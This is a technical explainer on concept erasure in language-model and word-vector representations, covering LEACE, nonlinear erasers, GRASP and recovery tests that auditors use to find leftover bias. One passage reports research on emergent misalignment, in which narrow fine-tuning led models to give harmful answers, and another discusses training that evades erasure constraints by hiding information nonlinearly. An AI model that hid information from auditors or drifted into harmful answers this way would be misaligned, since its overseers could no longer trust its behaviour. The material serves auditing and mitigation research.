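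Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the projection because they found that dozens to hundreds of directions carried gender in word vectors. Earlier work had removed only a few hand-picked directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". However, the number of rounds can overstate the number of separate copies of the information. A classifier's weights may not point along the difference between the group means, and when they don't, each round leaves part of that difference for the next. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection along the difference between the means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds.

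Unnecessary rounds also destroy other information. Iterative projection removed 360 dimensions from BERT, an early language model, over 20 rounds and still did not fully erase part-of-speech information. *LEACE* erased it by removing 17 dimensions.

### LEACE and affine concept editing

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, equalises the group means in one step. Let μ be the mean representation, Σ the covariance matrix, and W = Σ^(−1/2) the matrix that "whitens" the vectors, so that they vary equally in every direction. If Σ is invertible, the map is

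r(x) = x − W⁻¹PW(x − μ)

where P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the concept. For two groups whose means differ by δ = μ₁ − μ₀, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction estimates how far a person's vector lies towards group 1, and the map subtracts that multiple of the difference between the group means. This moves both group means to μ. Of all the affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that make the group means equal, LEACE changes the vectors the least in mean squared distance.

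*Affine concept editing*, which Karvonen and Marks used to neutralise race-related signals in their résumé experiments, is a close relative. In its simplest form, the developer takes the unit vector v = δ/‖δ‖ and moves everyone's projection on it to the midpoint between the groups:

r(x) = x − (v·x − m)v, where m = v·(μ₀ + μ₁)/2

This is the two-group LEACE formula without Σ⁻¹, measured from the midpoint instead of the overall mean. It also satisfies the equal-means condition because the means differed only along v, but it usually changes the vectors more than LEACE does.

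The midpoint matters because activations are often not centred on zero. If the two groups' average projections are 6 and 10, affine editing gives everyone a projection of 8, while deleting the direction gives everyone 0, a value the later layers may never have received. Karvonen and Marks found in preliminary tests that deletion worked for two of their models but severely damaged the Gemma-3 models. Affine editing did much less damage to them, although it lowered their scores on a general knowledge test more than it lowered the other models' scores.

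Erasing a concept at one layer may not last, because later layers are nonlinear and can turn a trace that no linear predictor could use into one that a linear predictor can use. *Concept scrubbing*, also from *LEACE*, therefore erases the concept at every layer. The developer fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the altered vectors through to the second layer, fits the next eraser there, and so on. Erasers that were all fitted on the original network could fail when applied together, since each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive.

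These guarantees apply to the data the developer used to fit the eraser. On that data, a linear probe fitted after LEACE scores at chance by construction, so an auditor learns nothing by running one there. On new data, small differences between the means can remain.

### Where the linear guarantee stops

Suppose a representation consists of two independent features, B₁ and B₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Suppose also that the forbidden consideration A is their exclusive-or, which is 1 exactly when they differ.

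| B₁ | B₂ | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both groups have the mean vector (0.5, 0.5), so the representation is already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves it unchanged. A linear probe fitted with logistic regression learns to output a constant and is right 50% of the time, while a nonlinear classifier that checks whether the features differ is right 100% of the time.

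The two definitions of guardedness also disagree here. The linear rule "guess 1 if B₁ + B₂ is above 0.5" is wrong only for (1, 1), so it is right 75% of the time. Logistic regression doesn't find this rule because a convex loss penalises the confident mistake at (1, 1) too heavily. If an employer interviews everyone whose sum is above 0.5, all applicants with A = 1 get an interview, but only half of those with A = 0 do. Linear guardedness guarantees that any linear score has the same average in both groups, but not that a cut-off on that score selects both groups at equal rates.

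Ordinary redundancy can cause the same problem. The toy model takes a majority vote among three copies of A. The group means differ by 0.8 in every feature, so LEACE removes the direction in which all three features rise together. It does this by subtracting each person's average across the three features from each feature and adding 0.5.

| Original features | After LEACE | Chance of guessing A correctly |
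|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 or 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.83, 0.83, −0.17 | 90% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17, 0.17, 1.17 | 90% |

A single edit acts on all three copies at once, which deleting features one by one could not do. When all three features agree, as they do for 73% of applicants, no information about A remains. For the other 27%, it is still possible to tell which feature differs from the other two and in which direction. A nonlinear classifier can use this to guess A with 90% accuracy for those applicants and 50% for the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.73 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.9 = 60.8%.

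The toy model's voting rule is such a classifier. If it counts every value above 0.5 as a vote for an interview and tosses a coin when all three equal 0.5, it interviews 60.8% of applicants with A = 1 and 39.2% of those with A = 0. The erasure narrows the gap from 94.4 to 21.6 percentage points but does not close it, even though the representation is perfectly guarded against linear predictors.

The layers after an eraser are usually nonlinear, so this limitation applies to almost any neural network. *LEACE* argues that linear erasure may still be enough in practice, because networks seem to store many concepts as linear directions. It also conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, no practical method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering the concept without damaging the rest of the representation. In the worst case, the representation could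 contain the concept in encrypted form, and an eraser would have to decrypt it before removing it.

### Erasure when the groups really differ

The forbidden consideration is often correlated with what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 0 are qualified for a job, and a model's score averages 1 for qualified applicants and 0 for others, regardless of group. The group averages are then 0.6 and 0.4, so a representation that supports this score cannot be linearly guarded. An eraser has to remove the 0.2 gap. If it does so by lowering group 1's scores relative to group 0's, a qualified member of group 1 will score 0.2 less on average than an equally qualified member of group 0.

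He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable. If the task label and the concept are associated, no linear score from a linearly guarded representation can have both of these properties:

- Its average differs between people with different task labels.
- Its average is the same in both groups among people with the same task label.

So an eraser that equalises the groups overall must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave linear information about the group among people with the same label. In one of their datasets, the task is to detect a collapsed lung from a chest X-ray, and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. Of 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 show a collapsed lung, so any useful diagnosis reveals a lot about whether the patient has a tube.

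Nonlinear erasure does not resolve the conflict. Even if the concept and the task label are independent, a representation can be independent of the concept and still reveal it to someone who knows the label. In an example from He and colleagues, the representation is 1 exactly when the task label and A differ, and the label corresponds to the fair coin in Tschantz's example.

Two responses reflect different views of what is forbidden. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) equalises the group means overall but keeps the representation's covariance with the task label unchanged. By the result above, this necessarily leaves group information among people with the same label. He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE, which equalises the group means separately within each task label. It removes at most two directions when both labels are binary, and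 the representation can still contain whatever group information the task label itself provides.

Task-conditional erasure makes sense if group differences in qualification are allowed to affect decisions. But if the "qualified" labels come from biased past decisions, it preserves the bias. It also requires data labelled with both the group and the task outcome.

*LEACE* applied global erasure to BERT representations from the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The typical gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their true occupation fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the occupation classifier to the erased vectors raised the gap again, to 0.158, even though the vectors were still linearly guarded for gender overall. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated that a dataset could be guarded for gender as a whole but not among nurses, so in each round they trained the gender classifier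 on people from one randomly chosen occupation.

### Matching whole distributions

An eraser can match more than the group means. *Representation Surgery* (2024) derives affine maps that also match the groups' covariances. This would address the exclusive-or of two features, because the covariance of B₁ and B₂ is positive in one group and negative in the other. But with the exclusive-or of three features, the means and covariances are identical in both groups, and A can be predicted only from all three features together. To prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering A, an eraser must give the groups the same distribution.

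Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, aim for this with a method called LEOPARD. It learns an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ that keeps r dimensions and discards the rest. Training minimises

γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²

The first term keeps U close to a valid projection. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between the two groups' distributions after the projection. With a suitable kernel (a measure of similarity between vectors), it is zero only if the distributions are identical. In the exclusive-or example, LEOPARD could keep B₁ and discard B₂, since B₁ alone has the same distribution in both groups.

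A smaller r erases more of the concept, but also more of the other information. The method assumes that the information about the concept lies in a linear subspace that it can discard, so a concept encoded redundantly in many directions requires a smaller r. Because MMD does not strictly enforce equal means on a finite sample, Saillenfest and Lemberger also offer a version that applies LEACE first.

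*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, an erasure method that is not limited to projections. It is motivated by a weakness in earlier kernel methods, which map the vectors into a larger space of nonlinear features and erase the concept linearly there. This blocks linear predictors in the larger space, but nonlinear predictors in that space can still succeed, so the exclusive-or problem recurs there.

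Obliviator uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. This adds up the squared covariances between smooth functions of the representation and smooth functions of the concept. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the two are independent. The method then repeats two steps:

1. Train a neural network to turn the current representation Xᵢ into a new one, Z, by minimising HSIC(Z, A) − τ₁HSIC(Z, X) − τ₂HSIC(Z, Xᵢ) − τ₃HSIC(Z, Y). Here X is the original representation, Y is the task label and the τs are weights. The developer can leave out the last term if there are no task labels.
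2. Find functions of Z that correlate strongly with X, Xᵢ and Y but not at all with A, and use them as the input to the next round.

Akbari and colleagues repeat the steps because the aims conflict, and a single optimisation would probably lose weaker signals that are useful for the task. The second step makes these signals more prominent before the next round of erasure. Working gradually also lets the developer see how much task performance falls with each further reduction in leakage.

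### The conditional autoencoder

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, point out a flaw in using HSIC to measure what an eraser preserves. Rescaling a representation changes its HSIC with the original but not how much information it contains. They still use HSIC for the erasure but measure preservation by reconstruction.

Their method trains two networks. An encoder e turns the representation x into an erased version z = e(x), and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from z together with the person's true value of the concept, a. Training minimises

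(1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − d(e(xᵢ), aᵢ)‖² + λ · HSIC(Z, A)

Since the decoder receives the concept separately, z does not need to contain it. The first term rewards the encoder for keeping everything else, and the second penalises any dependence between z and the concept. After training, the rest of the system uses only z. The method needs no task labels.

The main theorem assumes that X = f(U, A), where U is everything worth keeping, U is independent of A, and f never maps two different pairs (U, A) to the same representation. If Z is independent of A and the decoder reconstructs X perfectly, then

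I(X; Z) = H(X | A) = H(U)

Because Z is a function of X and independent of A, I(X; Z) = H(X | A) − H(X | Z, A), where I is mutual information, the number of bits that two variables share, and H is entropy. Perfect reconstruction means that Z and A together determine X, so the last term is zero and I(X; Z) = H(X | A). This is the most information about X that any representation computed from X and independent of A can retain.

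Simai and colleagues call these two conditions sufficient for perfect nonlinear guardedness. However, the independence of Z and A, which matters most to an auditor, is a premise of the theorem, not a conclusion. The theorem shows that Z can be independent of A without losing any of U. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training on a finite sample may satisfy neither condition, so an auditor still has to test for independence on new data.

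### Why redundancy strains the independence assumption

The theorem requires everything worth keeping (U) to be independent of the forbidden consideration (A), but a redundantly encoded consideration is correlated with many of the features worth keeping. For example, if U includes an applicant's college, U is not independent of race. Simai and colleagues accept that in such cases no eraser can preserve all of U and remove all of A.

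One can always try to define U more narrowly, as whatever part of the representation is independent of A. In the toy model, suppose the representation contains A and its three imperfect copies. The copies depend on A, but whether each copy matches A does not, because every copy is correct with probability 0.9 in both groups. The three indicators of whether a copy matches A can therefore serve as U, and the theorem's assumptions hold.

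In the group with A = 1, the most common pattern is for all features to be 1, and in the group with A = 0, it is for all features to be 0. Each pattern has probability 0.729 in its own group, far higher than any other, so an encoder that meets both of the theorem's conditions must give applicants with these two patterns the same code. If one of the features is college, the erased representation no longer records which college someone attended, only whether it was typical of that person's group. An employer who cares about the training the college provides loses that information, even though the method preserves U in full, as the theorem states.

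Simai and colleagues tested a milder violation in a simulation with three hidden coordinates, varying how strongly one of them depended on the concept. The erasure still worked as the dependence increased, and only the dependent coordinate became gradually harder to recover. This is reassuring if only one feature carries the concept, but if many features do, each of them would become harder to recover in the same way.

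### How much information erasure must remove

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a general limit. If an erased representation Z contains no information about A, then

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The three copies in the toy model together contain 2.27 bits of information, of which 1.41 remain once A is known. Any eraser that removes A completely must therefore discard at least 0.86 bits. This bound holds whenever the eraser receives only X, even without the paper's assumption that the set of representations is finite and each one occurs in only one group.

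If some leakage is acceptable, the paper uses an earlier result to limit the trade-off. Let ε(u) be the smallest possible leakage I(Z; A) for an eraser that keeps at least u bits about X. Then

max{0, u − H(X | A)} ≤ ε(u) ≤ u · I(A; X) / H(X)

A simple way to reach the upper limit is to release the full representation for a random fraction of people and nothing for the rest. In the toy model, the best eraser that keeps 2 of the 2.27 bits would leak between 0.59 and 0.76 bits about A.

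Real data may not allow an eraser to reach the lower limit. A count of bits also does not measure how valuable the information is, so an eraser could retain the maximum number of bits and still lose the one feature that predicts job performance.

### Separating two directions that nearly coincide

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, derive a geometric limit for linear erasers. Let u be the direction of a permitted feature and v the direction of the forbidden consideration, both unit vectors, with cosine ρ between them. The eraser P should leave the permitted feature alone, so Pu = u, and remove the forbidden one, so Pv = 0. Then P must stretch some vector by a factor of at least

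1 / √(1 − ρ²)

To see why, take u − ρv, the part of u perpendicular to v. Its length is √(1 − ρ²), but P maps it to u, whose length is 1.

| Cosine ρ | Minimum amplification |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 |

At ρ = 0.9, any noise or estimation error in the worst direction becomes about 2.3 times as large. At ρ = 1 or −1, the two features share an axis, so no linear map can remove one and keep the other.

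An eraser that does not amplify must damage the permitted feature. At ρ = 0.9, for example, removing v by orthogonal projection shortens the permitted direction to 44% of its length. Samanta and colleagues note that none of this contradicts LEACE, which is guaranteed to remove linear information about the concept with as little total change as possible, but not to preserve any particular feature.

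Redundancy also raises the minimum amplification. If several directions carry the forbidden consideration, the eraser has to remove the whole subspace they span, and ρ becomes the cosine between u and that subspace. Suppose a permitted feature has a cosine of 0.5 with each of three perpendicular copies. Removing one copy requires an amplification of at least 1.15. Removing all three requires at least 2, because the subspace they span contains most of the feature, with a cosine of √0.75, or about 0.87.

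### Preventing reliance during training

A developer can try to keep a model from learning to use the forbidden consideration during fine-tuning. In *concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, the developer finds a direction for the unwanted concept and removes it from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning. The model cannot lower its training loss by using that direction, so it has to learn the task from something else.

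Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, raise two objections. The developer has to know in advance which concept to remove and have labels for it. Removing the direction can also damage the task, because the original model may have used it legitimately. They argue that the developer should prevent *new* reliance on the concept and leave the concept itself in place. Their method, GRASP, has three stages:

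1. Fine-tune the model normally, using small updates to its weight matrices.
2. For each matrix, find the strongest single pattern in the update. This consists of an input direction v and an output direction u, which together form the matrix uvᵀ.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and start again. At every training step, remove the part of the gradient g that lies along this pattern: g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

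The strongest pattern is the unwanted factor only under two assumptions. First, the factor must push the weights in the same direction in every training example, while the real task consists of many skills that push in different directions. Second, the factor must be "surprising" to the original model, so that it produces larger gradients than the task does. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the method identifies the factor more accurately as the task becomes more varied and the factor more surprising. The projection then removes nearly all of the factor's contribution to later gradients and little of the task's.

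They tested GRASP on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In a coding model with 32 billion parameters, GRASP eliminated the harmful answers and kept 98% of the performance gained on the task. In a smaller model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, GRASP reduced harmful answers about fivefold. In a third experiment, fine-tuning on financial advice from right-leaning forums shifted a model's answers on political topics to the right, and GRASP more than halved the shift.

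A forbidden consideration in hiring may not meet these assumptions. A pretrained model has already learned that names, colleges and neighbourhoods correlate with race, so race may not be surprising to it, and the strongest pattern in the update may be part of the real task. GRASP also deliberately leaves in place any reliance the model had before fine-tuning. If several patterns carry the consideration, the model can still learn from the others when the strongest is blocked. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues extend the method to block several patterns per matrix, but the developer then has to choose how many to block based on the sizes of the patterns in the update, and a weaker copy of the consideration may be hard to distinguish from a pattern that belongs to the task.

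Concept ablation fine-tuning has a similar weakness, because the model can learn from any copy of the consideration that the chosen direction misses. *LEACE* also raises the possibility that training under erasure constraints in general might get around them by encoding the protected attribute in a completely nonlinear way.

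## Trying to recover what was erased

An eraser's guarantee covers only certain predictors and, usually, only the data the developer fitted it on. An auditor can check what survives beyond those limits with a *recovery test*, an attempt to predict or restore the forbidden consideration after erasure. The auditor does not need to know where the surviving copies are, because a probe takes the whole representation as input and can combine traces from any part of it.

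### How to run the test

1. Finish training the eraser and the model around it, and freeze both.
2. Collect representations of people whose data played no part in fitting the eraser. Split them into sets for training the probes, choosing their settings and testing them.
3. Train new probes from several families, such as linear classifiers, deep neural networks, support vector machines, nearest neighbours and boosted trees. The developer must not have used any of these probes to build the eraser or to decide when it was good enough.
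4. Give each probe several restarts and settings, and report how many. Run the same probes on the unerased representations to check that they can find the consideration when it is there.
5. Report the strongest probe's accuracy on the test set, its margin of error and the base rate. With 10,000 people in two equal groups, luck alone can easily move the accuracy by a percentage point.
6. Repeat the test within each task label, for example among nurses and then among surgeons.
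7. If the eraser is a known map that someone could invert, invert it and probe again.
8. Fine-tune a copy of the model on ordinary data that leaves the consideration out, and repeat the test.

### What an accuracy figure means

Suppose the two groups are equally large, and a decision rule says yes to a share p₁ of the people with A = 1 and a smaller share p₀ of those with A = 0. Anyone can turn this rule into a probe by guessing A = 1 whenever the decision is yes. The probe's accuracy is

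½p₁ + ½(1 − p₀) = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₀)

so the gap between the groups, p₁ − p₀, equals twice the accuracy minus one. No rule that sees only the representation can be more accurate than the best possible predictor. If that predictor has accuracy a*, the largest gap that any decision rule can produce is therefore

2a* − 1

A rule that outputs yes whenever the best predictor predicts A = 1 produces exactly this gap. Statisticians call this gap the total variation distance between the groups, and *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) uses it to bound the gap of any classifier. The toy model fits the formula. After LEACE, the best accuracy was 60.8% and the voting rule left a gap of 21.6 points.

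An auditor never observes a* directly and can only measure the accuracy of probes, which is a lower bound on a*. If a probe clearly beats chance on new data, this proves that the representation leaks the consideration and shows how large a gap is possible. Failure to beat chance is only weak evidence that the consideration was erased, because a better probe might succeed.

Simai and colleagues tested their conditional autoencoder with three kinds of probe on three datasets. One dataset is the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The other two consist of tweets in African-American or Standard American English, and the researchers use dialect as a stand-in for race.

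| Dataset | Base rate | Neural network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Tweets, "mention" task | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Tweets, sentiment task | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

The groups in the "mention" dataset are balanced, so the formula applies directly. A nearest-neighbour probe, which classifies each tweet by the most similar ones in its training data, was 57.3% accurate. A decision rule built on these erased representations could therefore still give positive decisions to one group 14.6 percentage points more often than to the other. An auditor who tried only the neural network would have found a possible gap of just 5.8 points. No family of probes was strongest on all three datasets.

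The last row looks the most reassuring but is the hardest to interpret, because 63.1% of those tweets are in Standard American English. Suppose a rule gives a yes to every tweet from the smaller group and to 58.5% of those from the larger group, a gap of 41.5 points. The tweets that get a yes are then split equally between the two groups, and every tweet that gets a no is from the larger group. Someone who sees only the decisions can do no better than always guess the larger group, so the best accuracy is exactly the base rate. To avoid this, the auditor can balance the groups in both the training and test data, or train the probe to maximise the average of its accuracies in the two groups. With that average, the formula holds for groups of any size.

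The task itself provides another check. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of the two groups whose true label is positive, and let e₁ and e₀ be a classifier's error rates in those groups. The share of a group that gets a positive prediction can differ from the true share by no more than the error rate, so

gap ≥ |π₁ − π₀| − e₁ − e₀

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) discusses the case in which the gap is zero, where the two error rates must sum to at least the difference between π₁ and π₀. An auditor can also use the inequality to check the probes. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of the other are qualified, and a classifier trained on the erased representations makes errors on only 3% of each group. The classifier's gap must be at least 14 points, so a probe that copied its decisions would be at least 57% accurate. Probes that score lower than that are too weak.

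### Adversaries and the gender direction

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested *adversarial training*, a common method of hiding an attribute. An encoder turns each tweet into a vector for a task such as predicting whether the tweet is happy or sad. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the tweet writer's race, gender or age from that vector. Training rewards the encoder for doing well at the task and for making the adversary fail.

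The adversary's accuracy ended up near 50%, which was chance in these balanced datasets. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new network with the same architecture as the adversary. The new network was more accurate than the adversary every time.

| Task and attribute | Probe, no adversarial training | New probe, after adversarial training | Gap still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
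| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12.0 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26.2 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17.0 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 14.6 points |

These results come from tweets that the researchers also used to monitor the training. On 166,000 tweets that had played no part in training, the accuracy for race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. The encoder had not fully cleaned even the tweets it trained on, since new probes also succeeded on held-out parts of the training data, with accuracies of 58.1% to 64.3%.

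Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. Making its network larger helped for some attributes but not others. In the sentiment task, using five adversaries at once lowered the accuracy of predicting race to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder could not learn the task at all. When the researchers made race correlate with sentiment, as it might in real data, race could still be predicted with 60.6% accuracy after training with a single standard adversary, and with higher accuracy after training with any larger one.

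Rare words may be part of the explanation. Elazar and Goldberg trained ten new probes and compared the tweets that at least nine classified correctly with those that only half did. The tweets in the first group contained significantly rarer words. The researchers suggest that the encoder saw these words too seldom to learn to hide the information they carried. If so, adversarial training removed the information carried by common words but left it in many rare ones.

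They also offer a proof that, in their balanced datasets, a classifier whose representation contains no information about group membership must treat people with the same true label alike. The exclusive-or example from the previous section contradicts this. The representation there is 1 exactly when the task label and A differ, so a rule that accepts only people whose representation is 1 accepts every qualified person with A = 0 and rejects every qualified person with A = 1. The auditor therefore has to repeat the test within each task label.

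In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two ways of removing gender bias from word vectors. One method deletes each word's component along a "gender direction", roughly the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". The other trains the vectors so that most of the gender information ends up in the last coordinate, which users can discard.

The researchers took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original vectors, leaving out explicitly gendered words such as "mother". They then used a standard algorithm to sort these words into two clusters without any gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of words after the first method and 85.6% after the second. The researchers also trained a support vector machine on 1,000 strongly associated words and tested it on another 4,000. It classified 88.9% correctly after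 the first method and 96.5% after the second, compared with more than 98% before debiasing.

Both methods left the similarities between ordinary words almost unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the methods had mostly hidden the bias. Their figures cover only the most strongly gendered words, so they overstate how well someone could guess a typical word's gender association. Even so, a résumé classifier that learned to favour men could do so using only these similarities.

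### Stronger erasers and stronger probes

More recent erasers are designed to resist nonlinear probes. Saillenfest and Lemberger compared their method, LEOPARD, with two earlier methods, FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to spread out the representations within each group. The table gives the accuracy of a neural-network probe, with LEOPARD at its strongest reported setting for each dataset.

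| Eraser | Gender in word vectors | Gender in biographies | Race in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.4% | 88.0% |
| FaRM | 52.7% | 58.8% | 53.7% |
| KRaM | 53.7% | 56.4% | 53.7% |
| LEOPARD | 51.8% | 54.1% | 56.8% |
| Base rate | 50% | 53.5% | 50% |

On the biographies, LEOPARD reduced accuracy in predicting gender to within a percentage point of the base rate, but it also reduced accuracy in predicting occupation from 80.0% to 54.1%. With a milder setting, accuracy was 55.9% for gender and 65.5% for occupation.

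Saillenfest and Lemberger also report the description length, which increases with the effort a probe needs to reach a given performance. By this measure, FaRM hid gender in the biographies better than LEOPARD, with 237 kilobits against about 194, even though the probe was almost five points more accurate on FaRM's output. An auditor should probably give more weight to accuracy, because a deployed model may train on enough data to learn even a difficult pattern.

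Akbari and colleagues used a tougher test, taking the highest accuracy from several nonlinear probes. The best of the earlier erasers left the attribute 8 to 12 points more predictable than chance on representations from the unmodified BERT language model, and 12 to 14 points more predictable when BERT was first fine-tuned for the task. The erasers they tested included KRaM, which had seemed to bring accuracy within three points of the base rate on the biographies in Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment. The two groups may have run KRaM differently, but the choice of probes could easily account for much of the difference. Simai and colleagues note that studies of erasure commonly use a small network with a single hidden layer as the probe, which makes erasers look better than they are.

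Akbari and colleagues' own eraser, Obliviator, brought probe accuracy down to roughly the base rate on every dataset. But they continued each round of erasure until their probes came close to chance, so they used the same probes to choose when to stop and to measure how well the method had worked. Simai and colleagues trained each eraser five times and reported the run with the best balance between low leakage and high task accuracy. That run may have come out best partly because the probes happened to do badly on it. In both cases, an auditor's new probes could find more leakage.

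The results also depend on the language model. At the settings Simai and colleagues highlight for the biographies, gender could be predicted from BERT's representations with about 56% accuracy and occupation with 74%. For Llama, the figures were about 63% for gender and 81% for occupation.

Simai and colleagues also tested for independence without training a probe. They measured the statistical dependence between the erased representations and race, then shuffled the race labels 500 times to see how much dependence would arise by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of tweets. On the original BERT representations, the test detected dependence in all 20 samples, even with only 1,000 tweets in each. On the erased representations of the "mention" dataset, it detected dependence in none of the 1,000-tweet samples, four of the 2,000-tweet samples and 13 of the 5,000-tweet samples.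 Only about one in 20 would be expected by chance. The erasure had greatly weakened the dependence but not removed it, and an auditor with 1,000 tweets would have missed what remained.

Another of their experiments shows how far a probe can fall short of the best possible accuracy. They tested whether probes could still identify toxic prompts after various methods had altered a language model's activations to steer it away from toxic text. After one method, which matches the means and covariances of activations from toxic and non-toxic prompts, a newly trained probe was 71.3% accurate. When the researchers applied the inverse of the method's map and trained another probe, it was 84.9% accurate. An invertible map destroys no information, so the best possible accuracy must have been at least 84.9% both times, and the first probe fell at least 13.6 points short of it.

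### Hidden or deleted

If a model stops outputting some information, that information may be gone, or the model may still encode it in a form that a small change would expose. Samanta and colleagues studied this in networks small enough to inspect fully. Each network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs the features. They trained each network to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the others. In the main experiment, B shares an axis with another feature, A, which points in the opposite direction.

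They first kept the encoder fixed, so that suppression could change only the output layer. In 100 such networks, B's output after suppression detected B with an average AUC of 0.505, which is close to guessing. They then restored one number, the bias of B's output, to its earlier value, and the AUC rose to 0.815. The presence of B had still been raising the output unit's internal score, but the altered bias kept it below the level at which the unit responds. Recovery was incomplete, since the restored output detected B 35.5% of the time at a cut-off that gave about 1% false positives.

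The researchers also tried replacing the internal score with its absolute value. This made B's output much larger but lowered the AUC to 0.159, because the output responded even more strongly to A than to B. So a larger output isn't evidence of recovery unless the auditor also tests inputs that lack the feature.

The result changed when suppression could also alter the encoder. In a matched set of 30 networks, restoring the bias gave an AUC of 0.820 if the encoder had been fixed, but only 0.501 if it had trained at the same rate as the output layer. The AUC of a linear probe of the compressed representation fell from 0.867 to 0.511. Boosted trees still detected B with an AUC of 0.722, although the other two tests suggested it was gone. An AUC that high guarantees that, for some cut-off on the trees' score, the share of inputs above it differs by at least 25 percentage points between inputs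 with and without B. The remaining trace was faint, since noise equal to 10% of the typical size of the activations reduced the trees to chance.

Training on the other features alone, without any penalty on B's output, weakened B almost as much. In these networks B is independent of the other features, so representing B only interferes with reconstructing them. A redundantly encoded consideration, however, correlates with other features and can help reconstruct them, so ordinary training is less likely to weaken it and may strengthen it.

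Fine-tuning can also restore a concept that does not appear in the new training data. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise whether an input satisfies at least one of several logical clauses. An input satisfies a clause when all of the clause's variables are true. They then used three methods to erase one clause. Gradient ascent trains the network to get that clause wrong. The task-vector method measures how the weights change when a network learns the clause and subtracts that change. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the old one on data without the clause.

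The researchers fine-tuned each network for up to 60 passes through the data and counted the clause as recovered if the network detected at least 80% of the inputs that satisfied it.

| Erasure method | Recovered after training on the erased clause | Recovered after training on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 100%, typically after 7 passes | 46%, typically after 37 passes |
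| Task vector | 100%, typically after 10 passes | 83%, typically after 14 passes |
| Distillation | 100%, typically after 17 passes | 0% |

The middle column is weak evidence that anything survived, because a network that had never seen the clause could also learn it from examples. The last column is more informative because the examples used there did not include the erased clause. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method had barely changed the weights that encoded the clause, and fine-tuning moved those weights almost exactly along the line of the original edit. Kodama and colleagues take this as evidence that training on the other clauses tends to undo the erasure. However, their criterion counts only correct detections, so a network that had become more likely to give a positive answer on any input would also meet it.

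Distillation worked best here because the researchers could assemble data without the clause. A developer who wants a model to ignore race has no such data if colleges, postcodes and hobbies all carry information about it. It is also unclear how far results from two-layer networks apply to language models. But developers often fine-tune models after an audit, and these experiments are a good reason to repeat the recovery test each time.

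### Certificates instead of probes

A certificate would replace the probe's lower bound with a proven upper bound on the gap that any later classifier could produce. Jovanović and Balunović (2022) obtain one in *FARE* by restricting what the encoder can output. One of their encoders is based on decision trees, which sort people into a limited number of leaves. If everyone in a leaf gets the same representation, a later classifier can only choose what to do with the leaf as a whole.

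The largest possible gap is then easy to calculate. Suppose a tree has three leaves, which contain 30%, 40% and 30% of one group and 20%, 40% and 40% of the other. The gap is largest, at 10 points, for a rule that accepts only the first leaf or only the first two. No later classifier can have a larger gap, however powerful it is.

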